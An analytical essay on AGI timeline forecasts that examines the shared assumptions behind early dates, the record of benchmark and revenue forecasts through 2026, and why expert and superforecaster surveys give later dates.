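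Three methods with a correlation of 0.7 provide as much information as 1.25 independent ones, so averaging them should narrow the uncertainty by about 11% compared with using one method. At a correlation of 0.2, they provide as much as 2.1 independent methods, and averaging should narrow it by about 32%. "Somewhat more confident" fairly describes any result in that range.

Forecasts can also agree closely because their errors are correlated. Suppose each method has a typical error of 24 months. Two methods with independent errors would typically differ by about 34 months, but two whose errors had a correlation of 0.7 would differ by only about 19. Three nearly identical dates could mean that each method's typical error is smaller than 24 months, or that the methods share most of their errors.

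By November the whole group had moved to earlier dates. If the new dates are right, the dates that all three methods gave in August were too late, and their agreement partly reflected a shared error.

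## Which assumptions do the early dates share?

Most of the dates before about 2033 depend on four assumptions:

- Trends that researchers have measured in AI continue.
- Success on benchmarks carries over to real work.
- AI that automates coding leads soon to AI with general ability.
- Computing power for AI grows quickly until about 2028 to 2030, then slows.

Results up to late 2026 strongly support the assumption about trends and partly support the one about benchmarks, but they hardly test the other two. The table shows roughly how much each assumption matters, though the delays aren't directly comparable because the milestones differ.

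| Assumption | Forecasts that depend on it most | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trends continue | METR's extrapolation, Greenblatt, AI Futures Project | If time horizons double every seven months instead of four, month-long tasks (at 50% success) move from September 2027 to August 2029 |
| Benchmarks carry over to real work | The benchmarks-and-gaps model for *AI 2027* | With FutureSearch's estimates of the missing skills instead of Lifland's, the superhuman coder moves from 2028 to 2032 |
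| Coding leads soon to general ability | AI Futures Project's AGI dates | Without AI's help with research, takeoff in Davidson's model lasts 12 years instead of 5 |
| Compute grows quickly, then slows | Full takeoff model, GATE, AI Futures Model | If effective compute grows half as fast from 2029, it reaches Davidson's requirement for AGI in late 2036 instead of late 2032 |

### Do the measured trends continue?

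Exponential trends end, often because whatever drives them becomes too expensive. Wiblin points to work suggesting that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding right answers, is extremely inefficient for the largest models. The cost of running AI agents may also be rising exponentially. If an agent that can do a week's work costs more than the person it replaces, a longer time horizon doesn't bring automation much closer.

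The trends have held so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had expected far too little progress, and AI experts somewhat too little. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, but not by a lot. What they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

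The table gives some of Todd's comparisons. The forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
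| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

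Todd's forecasts were too slow partly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. Todd often picked a number halfway between the old and new trends, and the new one continued. Todd also made the mistake of thinking in percentage points. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark can look out of reach for a long time and then be solved within a year or two.

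People who simply extended the recent trend did better. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, which found most of them through X and its newsletter. These are the median forecasts for five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
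| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the starting scores for some forecasters. The median forecasts were still good, and the largest error was an underestimate.

Together with METR's time horizons, these results are strong evidence that the fast trend lasted through 2026, but they are not independent of each other. Most of the measures depend on coding or mathematics, where a program can mark the answer, so one improvement in training could have raised nearly all of them. Todd was also limited to scoring questions that had an answer within 18 months.

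### Does success on benchmarks carry over to real work?

METR's extrapolation doesn't need this assumption to forecast performance on METR's tasks, but anyone who uses it to predict when a job will be automated must make the assumption. METR itself was wary of relying on a benchmark when it asked forecasters whether automated research might triple the pace of AI progress (METR, 2025). It decided that no single benchmark could compare models faithfully, so it defined progress by the economic value that an imaginary panel of experts would assign to the models.

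The usual objection is that benchmark tasks are cleaner than real ones. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a more thorough objection in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that AI changes the economy only as fast as people and organisations can adopt it, as electricity did. Better models alone wouldn't refute this. They contrast their view with *AI 2027* and think it is hard to find a middle ground between the two. They also warn readers against adopting their view just because GPT-5 was disappointing.

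The best reply so far is that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, and they reached $30.4 billion. Epoch AI considered whether forecasters had misread the question or started from an old figure, and concluded that neither explained most of the miss. Even *AI 2027* was too low. According to Todd, it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

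High revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but not that it can replace workers. An AI tool that doubles a programmer's output is worth a subscription, but the company still needs the programmer. Revenue of $100 billion is also only about a thousandth of the world's output. Todd finds no large effects on GDP or employment yet, but most forecasters, including those with early dates, expected none at this stage. This finding therefore doesn't help to decide between early and late dates.

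Mathematics offers a more direct test because it has both a benchmark and real unsolved problems. Todd expected a wide gap between AI's performance on the two, since a problem with a known answer may not require new insight, and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for solving something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, when the best FrontierMath score was 94%, though the result had still not been formally validated in October. By then AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

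In mathematics, skill on a benchmark carried over to real research almost at once. But a proof is either right or wrong, unlike a company's strategy. In METR's November 2026 results, models coded well but designed useless tests, which suggests that the gap between benchmark skill and real work is still wide where success depends on judgement.

### Does automated coding lead soon to general ability?

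Some early forecasts don't need this step. GATE models the automation of the economy's tasks without a coding stage, and Metaculus forecasters can expect a system to pass an exam and a Turing test whether or not it can run a research laboratory. The AI Futures Project's AGI dates depend heavily on this step. In January 2026, Lifland forecast an automated coder in early 2032 and TED-AI about three years later. If that gap were 12 years, the length of Davidson's takeoff without AI's help with research, TED-AI would arrive in 2044.

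Feedback from automation now matters much less for the milestone in between, the superhuman AI researcher. The simplest method that Lifland and colleagues used in November 2026 still gives a date in 2027, even though it assumes that automation speeds up research no further. Someone who doubts that AI can speed up its own development could therefore accept their date for the superhuman AI researcher and reject the one for TED-AI.

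Tadepalli objects to that last step because expertise in other fields may need data that only slow work in those fields can supply. The modellers reply that an enormous number of superhuman researchers would find ways to learn from less data. Both arguments are reasonable. No published result comes close to settling the disagreement, and Todd's scoring doesn't test either argument.

AI researchers have at times predicted the reverse order, with machines able to do every task before they can do an AI researcher's job. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the largest survey of its kind. As 80,000 Hours reports, the median researcher gave a 25% chance by the early 2030s that machines could do every task better or more cheaply than people, and a 50% chance by 2047. Yet the median chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job was only 5% by 2033 and 10%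 by 2043.

These answers can't all be right, since a machine that does every task can also do AI research. The researchers also gave only a 20% chance that all occupations would be automatable by 2079, although an occupation is a set of tasks. Their late dates for automated research are therefore weak evidence against the modellers, and may show little more than that people think differently about replacing a colleague than about finishing a list of tasks.

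### Does compute grow quickly until about 2030?

AI companies can't keep growing at their present rate for long. Epoch AI calculated that the leading developers' revenue grew 4.8-fold in 2025. Four more years at that rate, starting from $100 billion in mid-2026, would bring it to $53 trillion, nearly half the world's current output. Unless AI has transformed the economy by then, spending on chips will have to slow too. Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for such a slowdown when they lengthened the *AI 2027* takeoff to match the actual pace of progress.

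The early dates depend only on the fast growth. The slowdown lowers the odds for the years after 2030 and spreads the remaining probability over decades.

A 2022 forecasting tournament shows how much the fast growth matters. It asked superforecasters about some of the inputs to Cotra's compute-based model. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that using their answers, while leaving the amount of compute that AI requires unchanged, moved the model's median date for transformative AI from about 2050, with Cotra's own 2020 inputs, to about 2080. Transformative AI here means AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. The superforecasters' expectations for training compute soon proved too low, so the result shows the model's sensitivity to its inputs and is not a good reason to expect 2080.

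A slowdown delays AGI less if AGI is already close when the slowdown begins. Under Davidson's requirement, effective compute is still about four orders of magnitude too low at the start of 2029, and halving its growth rate adds four years. If longer thinking saves three of those orders of magnitude, the same slowdown adds about one year.

### Do the forecasts have the shape this implies?

If progress slows around 2030, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year, assuming it hasn't arrived already, should be high before then and lower afterwards. The condition is needed because without it, the probability for each year falls even if a forecaster expects a steady 20% chance every year, since AGI can first arrive in a later year only if it didn't arrive in an earlier one.

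The AI Futures Project's forecasts from August 2026 allow a rough check. Lifland and colleagues published the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of each author's forecast for the automated coder. The table converts these percentiles and the Metaculus quartiles for general AI into average yearly chances.

| Forecast | Yearly chance before the median | Yearly chance after the median |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 20% (June 2027–January 2030) | 4% (January 2030–October 2070) |
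| Halstead | 25% (January 2027–January 2029) | 7% (January 2029–January 2050) |
| Kokotajlo | 51% (January–November 2027) | 49% (November 2027–April 2030) |
| Metaculus, summer 2026 | 14% (March 2028–November 2030) | 11% (November 2030–October 2036) |

Lifland's and Halstead's forecasts have the expected shape. Kokotajlo's doesn't, but he gives a 90% chance of AGI by April 2030, which is before any slowdown. The drop is slight in the Metaculus forecast. Its forecasters may expect a milder slowdown, or robotics, which their question requires, may depend less on the size of training runs.

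Manifold's yearly markets from February 2025 imply a 21% chance of AGI in each of 2026 and 2027, and 19% in 2028. These chances are nearly constant, which is consistent with the assumption for those years, but the recorded prices end before the slowdown would begin.

"AGI When?", Manifold's Turing-test market, covers the later years. In about spring 2025, its traders put 62% on the years up to 2029, or about 19% a year, and the headline average was 2031. If they had expected 19% a year to continue, the average would have been 2029 or 2030. An average of 2031 requires the yearly chance to fall by roughly half after 2029, to about 10%. Because the headline is given only as a whole year, anything from 8% to 12% would fit.

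That matches the shape but doesn't prove that anyone was thinking about compute, because uncertainty about how hard AGI is produces the same pattern. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be easy, with a 30% chance of arriving each year, or hard, with a 5% chance. The overall chance for the first year is 17.5%. After five years without AGI, the hard case has become much more likely, and the chance for the next year has fallen to 9.5% even though nothing has slowed down.

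Market prices also combine the views of different people. If enthusiasts hold most of the contracts on early years and sceptics hold most of those on late years, the combined prices will fall in this way even if neither group expects compute growth to slow.

### What do forecasters with later dates disagree about?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 had also answered the first wave in 2025.

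LEAP's definition of AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system needs no robot, and it can cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This definition is a little easier to meet than TED-AI, which requires matching the very best experts, but it adds a cost limit.

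The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a median date of 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that included, the experts' overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional probability is 62.5%. Their forecasts also imply no early peak in the yearly chance of AGI arriving if it hasn't already, which is about 2.6% in the 2040s and 2.7% from 2050 to 2065.

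The question asks when most LEAP panellists will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), an earlier report on a similar question presented forecasts of how many panellists would choose a scenario as if they were the probability of that scenario. The institute later corrected the wording. The 2026 question does ask for a probability, and a delay in reaching agreement is unlikely to explain more than a few years of the gap between LEAP's forecasts and the modellers'.

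LEAP also asked about METR's time horizons at 80% success, so its answers can show where the disagreement starts. I calculated the implied doubling times in the table from each group's forecast for the end of 2026 and the year it gave for eight-hour tasks, assuming the middle of that year. I extrapolated the row for month-long tasks at the same pace.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
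| Time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 |
| Implied doubling time after 2026 | 34 months | 15 months |
| Month-long tasks at that pace | Late 2042 | End of 2033 |
| AGI, if it arrives by 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Wait from month-long tasks to AGI | About 8 years | 13 or 14 years |

The calculated rows are rough because the medians come from separate questions, but they suggest that the two groups have similar AGI dates for different reasons. The experts mostly rejected the assumption that trends continue. They expected horizons to keep doubling about every seven months until the end of 2026, with growth slowing drastically after that. The superforecasters expected a milder slowdown but a much longer wait between success on METR's tasks and AGI.

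That wait also explains most of the gap between the superforecasters and Greenblatt. In August 2025, Greenblatt expected AI to do month-long tasks in 2029, only about four years before the date in the table, but allowed just two to three and a half years from then to fully automated AI research. Automated research isn't AGI, but the modellers who forecast both put them at most a few years apart.

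Forecasters can agree about benchmarks and still differ by more than a decade about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil expects AGI to take several decades, and a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards it.

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also forecast faster gains on benchmarks, but an association within one group is compatible with a large disagreement between groups. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, 17 years before the AI researchers' median for much the same milestone. Respondents were mostly early in their careers and already interested in AI progress, so few of them may have held Erdil's view. Those with later dates forecast the 2025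 benchmarks slightly more accurately, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and a year of benchmark results couldn't show which group was right about AGI.

The panel's poor record on benchmarks counts against the experts' AGI date more than the superforecasters'. Both groups have often expected slower progress than occurred. Gizmodo gives the example of experts who in 2022 expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, a standard it reached in 2025. But a forecaster can underestimate benchmark scores and still be right that high scores don't mean much.

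Superforecasters have also moved their dates much earlier. In the 2022 tournament their median for "advanced AI" was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, while the experts' median was 2046. 80,000 Hours says the question used the Metaculus definition, but according to Hadshar the question replaced the model car task with Montezuma's Revenge, so the robotics requirement can't explain the late date. By 2026 the superforecasters' date for LEAP's arguably harder milestone was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. The panels and questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain.

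Wording alone can shift superforecasters' answers by decades. After the 2022 tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that cheap AI able to fully substitute for human labour would exist by 2070. Because their dates depend so much on wording, they are a weak basis for rejecting the early forecasts, but they show that many capable forecasters expect a long gap between AI passing tests and AI replacing workers.

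It will soon be possible to check whether progress slows as the experts expect. On 8 May 2026, near the end of the survey, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Even if horizons double only every seven months, they will reach eight hours in early 2027, three years before the experts' date. The superforecasters would also have been wrong about when the benchmark would be reached, but they could still defend 2047 because they expect most of the wait to come after that.
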